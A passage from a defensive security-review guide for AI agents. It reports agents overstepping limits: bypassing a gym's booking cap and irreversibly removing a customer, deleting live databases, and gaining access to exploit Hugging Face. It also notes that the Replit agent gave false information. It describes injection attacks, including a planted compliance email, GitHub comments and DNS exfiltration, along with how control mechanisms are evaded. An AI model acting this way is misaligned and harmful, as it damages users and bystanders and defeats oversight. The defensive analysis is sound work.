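The smallest case comes from Australia, where an AI assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to book gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate published advice about it the next day (ASD, 2026).

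ASD calls this specification gaming, meaning that the assistant technically achieved its goal in a way the user didn't intend. The assistant acted without approval and did something it could not reverse, so the incident involved both autonomy and a powerful action, even though the harm was minor. ASD's notice doesn't state what login the assistant used, whether that login was permanent, or how the assistant got around the booking limit.

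The user could have asked whether the assistant was able to change anything that belonged to other people. The gym could have asked whether its server would reject any booking outside the permitted period, or whether only the buttons on its website enforced the limit. The customer who lost a place had no say in what either of them decided. An ordinary review can easily overlook such people because they neither use the agent nor belong to the company that runs it.

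### Which factors each case needed

| Case | Outside attacker | Autonomy | Powerful action | Standing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, though only researchers are known to have used it | Yes | Disclosing company data | Yes |
| Salesloft Drift | Yes | Made no difference | Exporting customer records | Yes |
| Replit | No | Yes | Deleting a live database | Yes |
| PocketOS | No | Yes | Deleting a live database | Yes, by accident |
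| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Yes | Running code and exploiting flaws | Little at first; the agents gained more |
| Gym booking | No | Yes | Removing a customer from a waiting list | Not reported |

EchoLeak, Replit and PocketOS needed all three factors: autonomy, powerful actions and standing access. The Drift thefts needed only two. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents made up for the access they lacked, and Hugging Face had to defend itself against them as it would against any other attacker.

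Of these six cases, only EchoLeak followed the attack path that prompt injection makes possible, and it has no known victims. The cases are evidence that autonomy, powerful actions and standing access make malfunctions damaging, but they are weaker evidence that criminals are exploiting these factors through injected text.

OWASP's categories can draw attention away from a system's design. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) gives EchoLeak as an example of goal hijacking and Replit as an example of a rogue agent, a category it associates with misalignment and concealment. The Replit agent ignored instructions and gave false information, but an agent that misread a file name could have deleted the same database. Replit's main fix was to separate the databases, which works whatever the agent's reasons, as does Railway's delay on deletions. OpenAI is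 changing both its infrastructure and its training, which makes sense when agents are capable enough to find flaws in the infrastructure.

Three of the four cases without an outside attacker began when an agent met an obstacle and looked for a way around it. PocketOS's agent had a credential that didn't match, many of OpenAI's agents had tasks they could not solve, and the gym assistant faced a booking limit. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a similar, more recent case, in which a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected all the settings stored on the computer and exposed live passwords.

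Reviewers tend to trace what an agent does when everything works. They should also ask what it will try when the permitted route fails, and which other credentials and systems it could then reach.

### What published incidents can and can't show

A single well-documented incident proves that an attack path exists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar agents ran without trouble or how many failures went unreported. Cyera also sells products that protect against this kind of damage, so it has a commercial reason to look for such cases.

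The shortage of known injection attacks is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because some kinds of failure are much less likely to become public than others. A deleted database stops a business within minutes, but a stolen copy leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. Cloudflare did not know that anyone had copied its support cases until its suppliers told it six days later. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten deletions becomes public but only one in a thousand silent thefts does. If the public record then contained equal numbers of each, there would have been a hundred times as many thefts as deletions.

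Publicity also depends on who is affected and what they want. Crane wrote about PocketOS partly to put pressure on two suppliers. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that an agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted a disk holding backups of a production database. That complaint is on a support forum, marked as solved, with no public reply. By contrast, Tom's Hardware covered an agent that reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television series, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

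Some reports may also be wrong. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, the customer danniel-porto posted screenshots of a conversation in which an agent seemed to have erased all their data. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the agent's two changes had been discarded, and so never applied. Anyone counting incidents from forum posts would need to check each one against the system's own records.

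Even a careful investigation depends on the company's cooperation. METR worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though it says such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but says that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

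The published cases also can't be used to measure how much each factor raises the risk. Autonomy appears in five of the six, but it might be just as common among agents that have never caused trouble, and nobody has published a matched comparison group of such agents. The argument for removing a factor depends instead on the details of each incident. For example, PocketOS would have kept its database if the token involved had only allowed editing domains.

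## Who can influence the agent, and how often does it obey an attacker?

Model developers now run tests to measure how often agents obey planted text, which published incidents don't show. The results matter to a deployment only if an attacker can put text where its agent will read it, so the reviewer first works out who could do that.

### Listing what the agent reads

The list should cover everything that reaches the agent's context, including text that nobody thinks of as a message, such as file names and error reports. A good way to build it is to trace each passage in the complete log of an ordinary run to its source. The log may show sources that the team forgot to include in the data-flow diagram.

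For each source, the reviewer asks who can write to it and whether the agent can tell who did. Evidence of authorship has to come from outside the text, because anyone can write "this is the finance director" in an email. A mail server's confirmation that the email came from the director's account is some evidence, although an attacker may be using the account.

| Source | Who can write to it | What the agent can know about the author |
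|---|---|---|
| User's messages | The user, and whoever wrote anything the user pastes in | Which account sent the message, but not where pasted text came from |
| Emails | Anyone who has the address | The sending account, if the mail server checks it |
| Web pages | The site's owner, advertisers and people who post comments | The site's address, but not who wrote each paragraph |
| Documents | Everyone with editing rights, and the authors of any imported text | Perhaps the last editor, but rarely the author of a given line |
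| Tool outputs | The tool's supplier, and whoever entered the data it returns | Which tool ran, but often not who wrote the data |
| Code repositories | Contributors, and often anyone who can post a comment | The account that posted |

Teams tend to call a source "internal" when it sits on their own systems. The procurement agent's supplier database is internal in that sense, but outsiders write part of it if suppliers fill in their own company descriptions on a web form. An adequate answer lists who can write to the source and the mechanism that keeps everyone else out. The source is only as trustworthy as the least trusted person who can write to it.

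Web pages are particularly difficult because one page can have many authors. Anthropic counts every page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible route for malicious instructions. A list of approved sites helps less than it seems to, because even a reputable newspaper's site may carry adverts and readers' comments.

Code repositories have the same problem. infosecge's *Comment and Control* describes how Aonan Guan, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong compromised coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through GitHub comments, without needing a server of their own. A team that checks only who can change the code could easily miss this route, because many more people can comment on a public project.

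Even the user's own messages may contain pasted text that an outsider wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, records results similar to or better than those of its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test it includes. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that while the model got better at resisting instructions in web pages and tool results, it got worse at resisting those in text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists pasted text among the topics that need attention.

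If a clerk pastes a supplier's letter into the chat and asks for a summary, the letter arrives through the same channel as the clerk's instructions. The software could provide a separate box for outside material and label its contents, but the model might still ignore the label.

An attacker can also influence the agent through notes it saves for later sessions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One team attacked Claude's browser extension, and another poisoned an agent's memory.

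### Pairing sources with destinations

A stranger's text does little harm if the agent can do nothing dangerous after reading it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) therefore uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering. A source is a way to influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

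The reviewer can draw a grid with sources down the side and destinations across the top, so that each cell is a possible attack path. For the clerk's email assistant, incoming mail is a source and the send function is a destination. Links and images in the assistant's answers are another destination, as in EchoLeak. The reviewer can cross out a cell only if something other than the model keeps its source and destination apart, for example by removing the send function before the agent opens a stranger's message.

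The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two each produce a single result for the whole agent, whereas the grid shows where a control would have to go. The grid also covers false payments as well as stolen data. However, it can get large, since ten sources and eight destinations make eighty cells. Grouping sources by who can write to them usually makes it manageable.

OpenAI illustrates the method with an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The planted email reads like an ordinary follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring, with requests to review employee data, finalise job descriptions and check a budget. It also says that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to fetch employee profiles, and asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for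 anything about a new employee process, the attack worked half the time.

Nothing in the email looks like a computer attack. OpenAI has found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away. OpenAI says filters that try to sort malicious inputs from normal ones usually miss such attacks, because they have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter can't check whether the company has a compliance validation system.

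OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so a separate system caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a comparable control called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. When it detects this, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

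Safe Url can work without detecting the lie, but it must detect the information being disclosed, and the user must read the warning. It protects only against disclosure, so the procurement agent would need another safeguard to stop a false payment.

OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows about fail because safety training makes the model refuse. But OpenAI may not hear of the attacks that succeed, because users have little reason to read through a long log of tool calls if the final answer shows no sign of an attack.

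### Measured success rates

The success rate depends heavily on how the attack arrives. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If those scores are the shares of attacks that failed, about one in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with one in 35 indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' mail.

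Anthropic's results show how much the setting matters. The table combines VentureBeat's figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 with The Decoder's figures on later models. In the graphical-interface test, the agent operated software through its windows and buttons. The last three rows are from an indirect prompt injection benchmark that the security company Gray Swan runs.

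| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
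| Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The rate at which Opus 4.6 obeys an attacker ranges from 0% to 78.6%, so a single figure for the model would mean very little. The 0% result doesn't show that coding agents in general are safe. Guan and colleagues compromised three, including Anthropic's own tool for reviewing the security of code, which read comments that outsiders could write.

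The models are clearly improving on the Gray Swan benchmark, where comparison is fairer. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result up to then. Opus 5 later did better, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the benchmark. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

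Anthropic has since released newer versions of all these models, so the table is more useful for learning how to read such figures than for the figures themselves. A team using Claude Fable 5.2 should start with the prompt injection section of that model's card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card.

### One attempt and two hundred

The 17.8% and 78.6% for Opus 4.6 come from the same setting, but the attacker gets more attempts in the second. The repeated-attempts formula doesn't predict the second figure from the first. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 17.8% of the time, the chance of at least one success would be about 95% after 15 attempts and almost 100% long before 200.

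The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were harder to attack than others. In some, the attacker probably got through quickly, while in about a fifth, 200 attempts weren't enough. A reviewer doesn't know which kind a particular deployment resembles, but an attacker can find out by trying.

An attack success rate can count scenarios or individual attempts, and the reviewer should find out which before recording it. Digital Applied (2026) reports a 0.41% attack success rate against Fable 5 in coding tests, with 200 attempts per scenario. If attackers broke 0.41% of the scenarios after 200 attempts at each, that is an excellent result. If 0.41% of individual attempts worked, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time.

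### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Even a large number of attempts is a weak test if the attacker only repeats known tricks, because a real attacker can study the finished defence and write a new attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) used adaptive attacks of this kind to get past twelve published defences. A defence that stops every attack in a fixed collection may work only against similar attacks.

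Developers have responded by building better attackers. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with one that tries and combines many techniques known to work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that the company could fix before release. Such attackers are a much better test than a fixed list of attacks. But a model trained against one attacker may cope better with that attacker than with an unfamiliar one, so results from outside testers are still valuable.

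PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from outside the main laboratories, gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether the attacker steals data, deploys ransomware or changes a system. PromptArmor reports higher success rates against leading models than any other benchmark, and the only known successes against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It is a security company, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise such results. Even so, if one benchmark finds no successful attacks on a model and another finds some, the first result partly reflects the benchmark used. GrantBox, from March 2026, also comes closer to a reviewer's concerns, because it tests how agents use real privileges.

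### Is the model robust enough to count as a control?

The case for relying on the model has become much stronger. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that no agentic system was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Since then, *Prompt Injection Robustness* (hugobowne) reports, single-attempt success on one Gray Swan benchmark has fallen from about 18% for Opus 4.6 to 0.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, where it stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. Security teams also rely on plenty of imperfect controls, including their own staff. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

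The opposing view is that the design has to stay safe even when an attacker fools the model. OpenAI takes this position, and Fortune (2025) reported its view that some attacks on AI browsers will probably persist. The successful attacks on working products in 2026 support this position by showing that products built on well-tested models can still have vulnerabilities, though they don't prove that the newest models are easy to fool.

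An agent's robustness can also change when its model is replaced but its design stays the same. A team that moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have seen equal or better results on every injection test in the card, but its staff's habit of pasting in letters would have become riskier. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, its best model on the Gray Swan benchmark at the time, accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. That finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not an injection test, but the planted email about employee profiles contained a claim of this kind.

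The second position is better for powerful actions. A robust model reduces how often an attack works but doesn't limit the loss when one does. A cap on payments limits the loss however persuasive the attacker's email is. For actions that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as labelling a message, a robust model may be enough on its own. OpenAI's refund example fits this division, since an employer trains its staff to spot liars but still caps refunds.

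### What a low rate allows a reviewer to infer

If attackers fail in all 129 scenarios, their true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at a 95% confidence level. This calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will face. Real attackers choose their targets and methods, so the true rate could be higher.

A published rate applies to a deployment only so far as the test resembled it. The reviewer should compare:

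- the exact model version and the safeguards switched on
- the sources that carried the attacks
- the tools the agent could use
- the number of attempts, and whether the attacker could adapt between them

Even with a mismatch, a low rate is a good reason to prefer one model over another that did worse on the same test, and it suggests that casual attacks will mostly fail. But it isn't a reason to cross out a cell in the grid. OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

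The reviewer should also consider what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose the procurement agent matched Opus 5's result on the Gray Swan benchmark, so that fifteen attempts gave an attacker a 2% chance of success. If success meant a false payment of £50,000, those attempts would be worth £1,000 on average, and fifteen emails cost almost nothing to send. If the agent could pay out no more than £200, the same attempts would be worth £4.

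## Which actions can the agent take, and what limits them?

The £200 limit on the procurement agent's payments only helps if it covers every way the agent can move money. If the agent can also edit a supplier's bank details, an attacker can redirect the next genuine payment without reaching the limit. To find such gaps, the reviewer needs to list the agent's actions, which usually far outnumber its tools.

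### From tools to actions

An online shop's customer-service agent might have four tools: customers, email, payments and storage. The reviewer can tell little from these names about what each tool can do. The payments tool, for example, may be able to look up a payment, refund it, or change the bank account that receives the shop's income. These operations need separate entries because they do different kinds of damage. The reviewer reads each tool's definition, lists every operation it accepts and records six facts about each one. The table shows these facts for four of the agent's actions, as a reviewer might find them before anyone has set limits.

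| | Read a record | Send an outside email | Issue a refund | Delete a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted arguments | Any customer number | Any address, any text | Any order, any account, up to the price paid | Any backup |
| What it changes | Nothing | Nothing inside the shop | The shop's bank balance | The shop's ability to recover its data |
| Who is affected | The customer | The recipient, and anyone the text describes | The shop | The shop and all its customers |
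| Largest loss per call | One customer's details | Everything the agent has read, or a fraud in the shop's name | £400, the dearest item | All the shop's records, if the live copy also fails |
| Call rate | 60 an hour | 60 an hour | 30 an hour | No limit |
| Reversible? | Yes, unless the details leave the shop | No | Rarely, once the money has gone | No |

The last row needs the most checking, because teams often call an action reversible when they have a backup or an undo button. The reviewer should ask who would undo the action, how long that would take and when anyone last tried. PocketOS eventually got its database back, but too late for the next morning's customers. A delay can make an action reversible, as Railway's 48-hour wait does for deletions.

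### One tool, many actions

Some tools allow too many different actions to fit in a single row. A shell can run any command on a computer, including commands that read files, delete them, install software or send data out. A browser can do whatever the logged-in user could do by clicking. A general database query can fetch one order, copy every customer's details or delete the whole table, depending on its text and the login it uses.

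Filtering shell commands by their text works badly because the same command can be written in many ways. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tried 117 commands disguised with tricks such as shortened file names, environment variables and Python scripts. A gate that matched each command's text let 43.6% of them through.

It is usually better to replace a general tool with narrow ones, such as a function that takes an order number and returns that order. Coding agents often need a shell, though, and then the limit has to be enforced below the shell. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts its monitor at the edge of the virtual machine that contains the agent. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has just written all reach that monitor as the same kinds of file and network operations. The inventory should therefore list the files and servers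 a shell can reach, rather than the commands the team expects.

Web requests belong in the inventory even when the agent only reads pages, because the URL it requests can carry data to the site's owner. Hempel and colleagues' monitor searches each outgoing request for sensitive values the agent has read, but it misses values the agent encodes before sending.

A short list of permitted sites is a firmer limit, but it can still leave a gap. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a setup that blocks all outgoing traffic from the agent except to an internal gateway, one model provider and the service that looks up domain names. Its sample policy allows lookups of any name. An attacker who owns a domain could therefore have the agent look up a name under that domain that begins with stolen text, and the attacker's name server would receive the text.

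### Sorting the actions

A reviewer can sort each action by asking four questions in order.

1. Does the job not need this action, or would a single wrong call be unbearable? Forbid it.
2. Would the organisation accept the worst loss that could build up before anyone noticed? Allow it freely.
3. Could a limit on the amount, number or recipient bring that loss down to an acceptable level? Cap it.
4. If none of these applies, require a person's approval for each call.

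For money, the worst loss is roughly

largest loss per call × calls per hour × hours until someone notices

The shop's agent can issue thirty £400 refunds an hour. If nobody checks between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m., it could pay out £192,000 overnight. If the shop limited refunds to £50 each and £500 a day in total, and allowed them only to the card that paid, the most it could lose overnight would be £1,000, because the night covers two dates.

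The agent can read records without approval once the tool returns only those of the customer whose case is open. Outside email needs approval because a single message can disclose everything the agent has read, so capping the number of messages wouldn't prevent a leak. The shop could make an exception for fixed notices, such as "your parcel has left", sent to the address on file. The agent never needs to delete a backup to answer customers, so the shop should forbid deletion by removing both the tool and the permission behind it.

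AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* is stricter about money. AWS wants organisations to start with a person deciding every financial transaction, every change to high-value live data and every sensitive message to outsiders. It also warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex, which is a good reason to let the agent issue small refunds up to a cap instead of queueing them for approval. AWS expects some actions to stay prohibited however well an agent performs, because their consequences would be unacceptable.

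For agents that run servers, Podala Narasimha suggests pairing every tool that makes changes with one that only proposes them, for a person to review and merge. The agent can use the proposing tool freely. Direct changes to live systems need approval, except deletions, which the system always refuses.

### One refund through a policy check

AWS wants every interaction between the agent and the outside world to pass through fixed controls outside the model, which it calls a security box. It sells a gateway of this kind that checks the individual arguments in a tool call as well as the tool's name. The gateway's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies. Staff can draft a rule in ordinary English but should review the Cedar version.

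Suppose a customer writes that order 5512 qualifies for a £400 goodwill refund to a new bank account. If the model acts on this claim, it produces a refund request with that order number, amount and account. The surrounding software sends the request to the gateway, which is the only route to the payment system.

The gateway identifies the agent and the open case from its own records, since an attacker could influence anything the model writes about them. It then checks the arguments. The order belongs to this customer, but £400 is over the £50 limit and the account isn't the card used to pay. The gateway refuses the request, so it never reaches the payment system.

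If the customer had asked for £45 back on the original card, the refund would have gone through even if the complaint was a lie. The gateway can't check whether the complaint is true, but it limits the loss to £45. It also has to keep a running total, because a rule that checks each call separately can't enforce a daily cap.

The wording of the refusal also matters, because several agents in the earlier incidents caused damage while trying to get around an obstacle. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) returns a fixed message that suggests a safe alternative, such as saving a draft for approval. It also ties each approval to the exact request. If the agent changes the recipient after a person has approved an email, the component that sends email will refuse to send it.

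### Progent: permissions for each task

The shop can keep the same refund rule because its agent does only one job. A general assistant may need to send email for one request but not for the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a new set of rules for each request. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against those rules and blocks any call they don't allow.

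In one Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding those permissions. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

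A planted instruction could also fool the model that writes the rules. To deal with this, Progent compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent requires approval only for policy changes that would allow something the old policy didn't, which guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval.

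As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, attacks that stay within the agent's permissions still work. Attacks that only change what the agent tells the user also work. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. The system automatically approved every request for wider permissions in that test, so the result is evidence that the model writes good rules but barely tests the guarantee. No attacks succeeded when a careful person reviewed the rules. This added only modest work because just 6% of rule changes needed approval.

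Later tests were less favourable to Progent. Hempel and colleagues compared it with their own system and found that 11.5% of attacks succeeded against Progent when using a different model, GPT-4.1. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 82.7% to 78.2%.

### CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's possible steps before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, which an interpreter runs, calling the tools as needed. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, then checks those labels against a policy before every tool call.

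Untrusted text can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. If the clerk asks when an invoice is due, the program has no step that sends mail, and the supplier's message can't add one.

The label policy matters when the program sends something. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the second model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps its untrusted label. The policy in that example checks only the subject and body. A company sending bank details would also need to check the recipient.

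CaMeL doesn't try to stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways to leak information indirectly, one of which uses errors the attacker triggers.

Limiting an agent's actions can also stop it from completing much of its ordinary work. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, Hempel and colleagues found that CaMeL cut attack success from 47.0% to 0.2% but also cut ordinary tasks completed from 82.7% to 38.0%. *AutoDojo* (2026), which rewrites its attacks to get past each defence, reports a similar trade-off with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With CaMeL, 0.3% of attacks got through and the agent completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 3.6% and 57.9% with Progent. CaMeL also requires the model to generate nearly three times as much text, according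 to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

Most failures happen because the program has to anticipate everything. The program would fail on Alice's to-do list, because nobody knows which tools the task needs until the agent has read the email.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial-maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off the policies on labels and told the planning model in advance what each tool's output would look like, so completion could fall further in a full deployment.

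Stronger models also make CaMeL's benefit harder to measure. In a second benchmark, none of 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might do better. CaMeL's advantage is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. The researchers also found that this guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a chain of agents, because one agent can pass untrusted text to the next as an instruction.

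### Separating the planner from the executor

Companies have long stopped the same employee from both requesting and approving a payment. Jing's study, from September 2026, applies this principle to agents with four roles:

- a planner drafts each action
- a policy gate answers allow, ask or deny
- an executor rechecks the approval and runs the action
- an auditor reviews the log on a schedule

Jing tested eight versions of the system, from one with no controls to the full design inside a sandbox. The 313 cases included 54 ordinary operations, 74 openly dangerous ones and 122 disguised ones. Another 31 tampered with actions after approval or misused approvals, and 32 broke part of the system to see whether it failed safely.

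With no controls, 98.3% of the disguised commands that could run got through. The four roles reduced this to 30.8%, and the final version reduced it to 7.7%. Jing credits the second drop to the operating system's sandbox, so a team that copies the roles without it should expect a rate closer to 30.8%. The final version also refused 11.1% of ordinary operations.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 relevant commands in the real sandbox, five took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is misleading because the simulation had predicted that five other commands would take effect. One of the commands that did take effect deleted a file outside the permitted area because the file was on a different disk volume. A reviewer should therefore ask for a test of deletion as well as writing.

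The tests also exposed bugs that design review had missed. An attacker could get a harmless file approved, swap its contents and have the executor run the new version. Rechecking the file just before it ran raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another bug let an agent use the same approval twice.

For comparison, Jing gave three language models a written instruction to seek approval before anything dangerous, and ran 150 cases five times each. Across the models, 94.7% of the disguised commands got through. The scoring was strict, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve itself. The variation between runs is harder to dismiss. Even with randomness set to zero, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. By contrast, the policy gate always makes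 the same decision about the same action under the same rules.

### Seven layers on Kubernetes

A single gateway can have a bug or a badly written rule. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 framework adds further limits for agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. It assumes that the attacker already controls the agent completely.

| Layer | Main control | What it is meant to stop |
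|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate identity for each agent, combined with the requesting user's rights | A user borrowing the agent's wider access |
| Authorisation | Rules that Kubernetes applies to every change | Forbidden changes, even with a stolen token |
| Execution isolation | A separate kernel (the core of an operating system) for code the agent writes | Malicious code taking over the server |
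| Network | No outgoing connections except to listed names | Stolen data reaching the attacker |
| Tool gateway | Checks on arguments, tool descriptions and call rates | Harmful calls, altered tools and runaway loops |
| Data and secrets | Passwords stay out of the context, and memory records its sources | Leaked passwords and poisoned memory |
| Detection | Monitoring of programs and logs, with a way to switch the agent off | Attacks that got past the other layers |

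Approval rules and spending budgets apply to all seven. A circuit breaker also hands a problem to a person after repeated failed repairs, for example when an agent keeps restarting a service but the fault is elsewhere.

In one of the framework's examples, an attacker writes an instruction in a log for the agent to free up capacity by reducing the checkout service to zero copies, which would switch it off. Changing the number of copies is a normal operation, so a rule based on the tool's name wouldn't help. Instead, the gateway rejects zero as an argument. If the gateway is misconfigured, Kubernetes still rejects the change.

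Podala Narasimha reports no measured results, and the layers may be less independent than they appear in the table, since one person could make the same mistake in both rules. But Jing's sandbox result supports having a lower layer to catch what a policy misses. The online shop doesn't need all seven layers, but it should also set its refund cap inside the payment system, where it would still apply if the gateway had a fault.

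### Do tight limits make the agent useless?

The main objection to all these limits is that people use agents because they can handle unexpected situations, and a strict rule blocks unexpected actions whether or not they are harmful. Hempel and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 show that limits can block harmless actions, and that whether they do depends heavily on how the limit works.

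| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| Progent | 78.2% | 11.5% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| KAIROS | 85.1% | 2.7% |
| KAIROS, refusing everything its rules can't clear | 42.7% | No measurable change from 2.7% |

The two KAIROS versions use the same rules. The strict version refuses any action whose destination or other key details don't come from a trusted source. The normal version holds such an action while the agent carries on, either by making file changes in a copy or by keeping back an outgoing message. Before anything becomes permanent, a second model compares the held actions with the user's request and decides whether to allow them. Waiting helps because the evidence often comes later. For example, a script that the agent installs from a set-up guide may look ordinary until it runs and tries to send out a private key.

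A request for a web page can't be held, because the agent needs the reply, so the second model has to decide at once. Attackers can also try to persuade that model, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded when attackers adapted their wording. The benchmarks use simulated tools, so they test the decisions more than the barrier around the virtual machine.

The objection is strongest for open-ended work. On 60 tasks where the agent works out what to do as it goes, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of them, KAIROS 51.7% and Progent only 6.7%. When the tasks also contained attacks, KAIROS completed 37.1% and the undefended agent completed 55.5%.

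The case against strict limits is much weaker for an agent with a narrow job. The shop's rules on refunds and backups block almost nothing that customer service requires, and larger refunds can still go to a person. Some work is also blocked because of faults that a team can fix. Jing traced all six wrongly refused operations to one mismatch, in which the policy gate allowed writing to folders that the sandbox did not. A team should review the calls that a limit has blocked before loosening it for seeming too strict.

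## Whose authority does the agent hold, and for how long?

The shop's payment system can enforce a refund cap only on a login it recognises. If the agent signs in with the manager's password, the system applies the manager's limits and records the agent's actions under the manager's name. For each tool, the reviewer therefore has to find out whose login the tool uses, what else that login gives access to, and when the login stops working.

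### Four ways to give an agent authority

Suppose a support employee asks the shop's agent to look up an order. The agent could access the orders database with the employee's own session, a delegated token, a service account shared with other programs, or its own identity.

| | What the agent can reach | Name in the log | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
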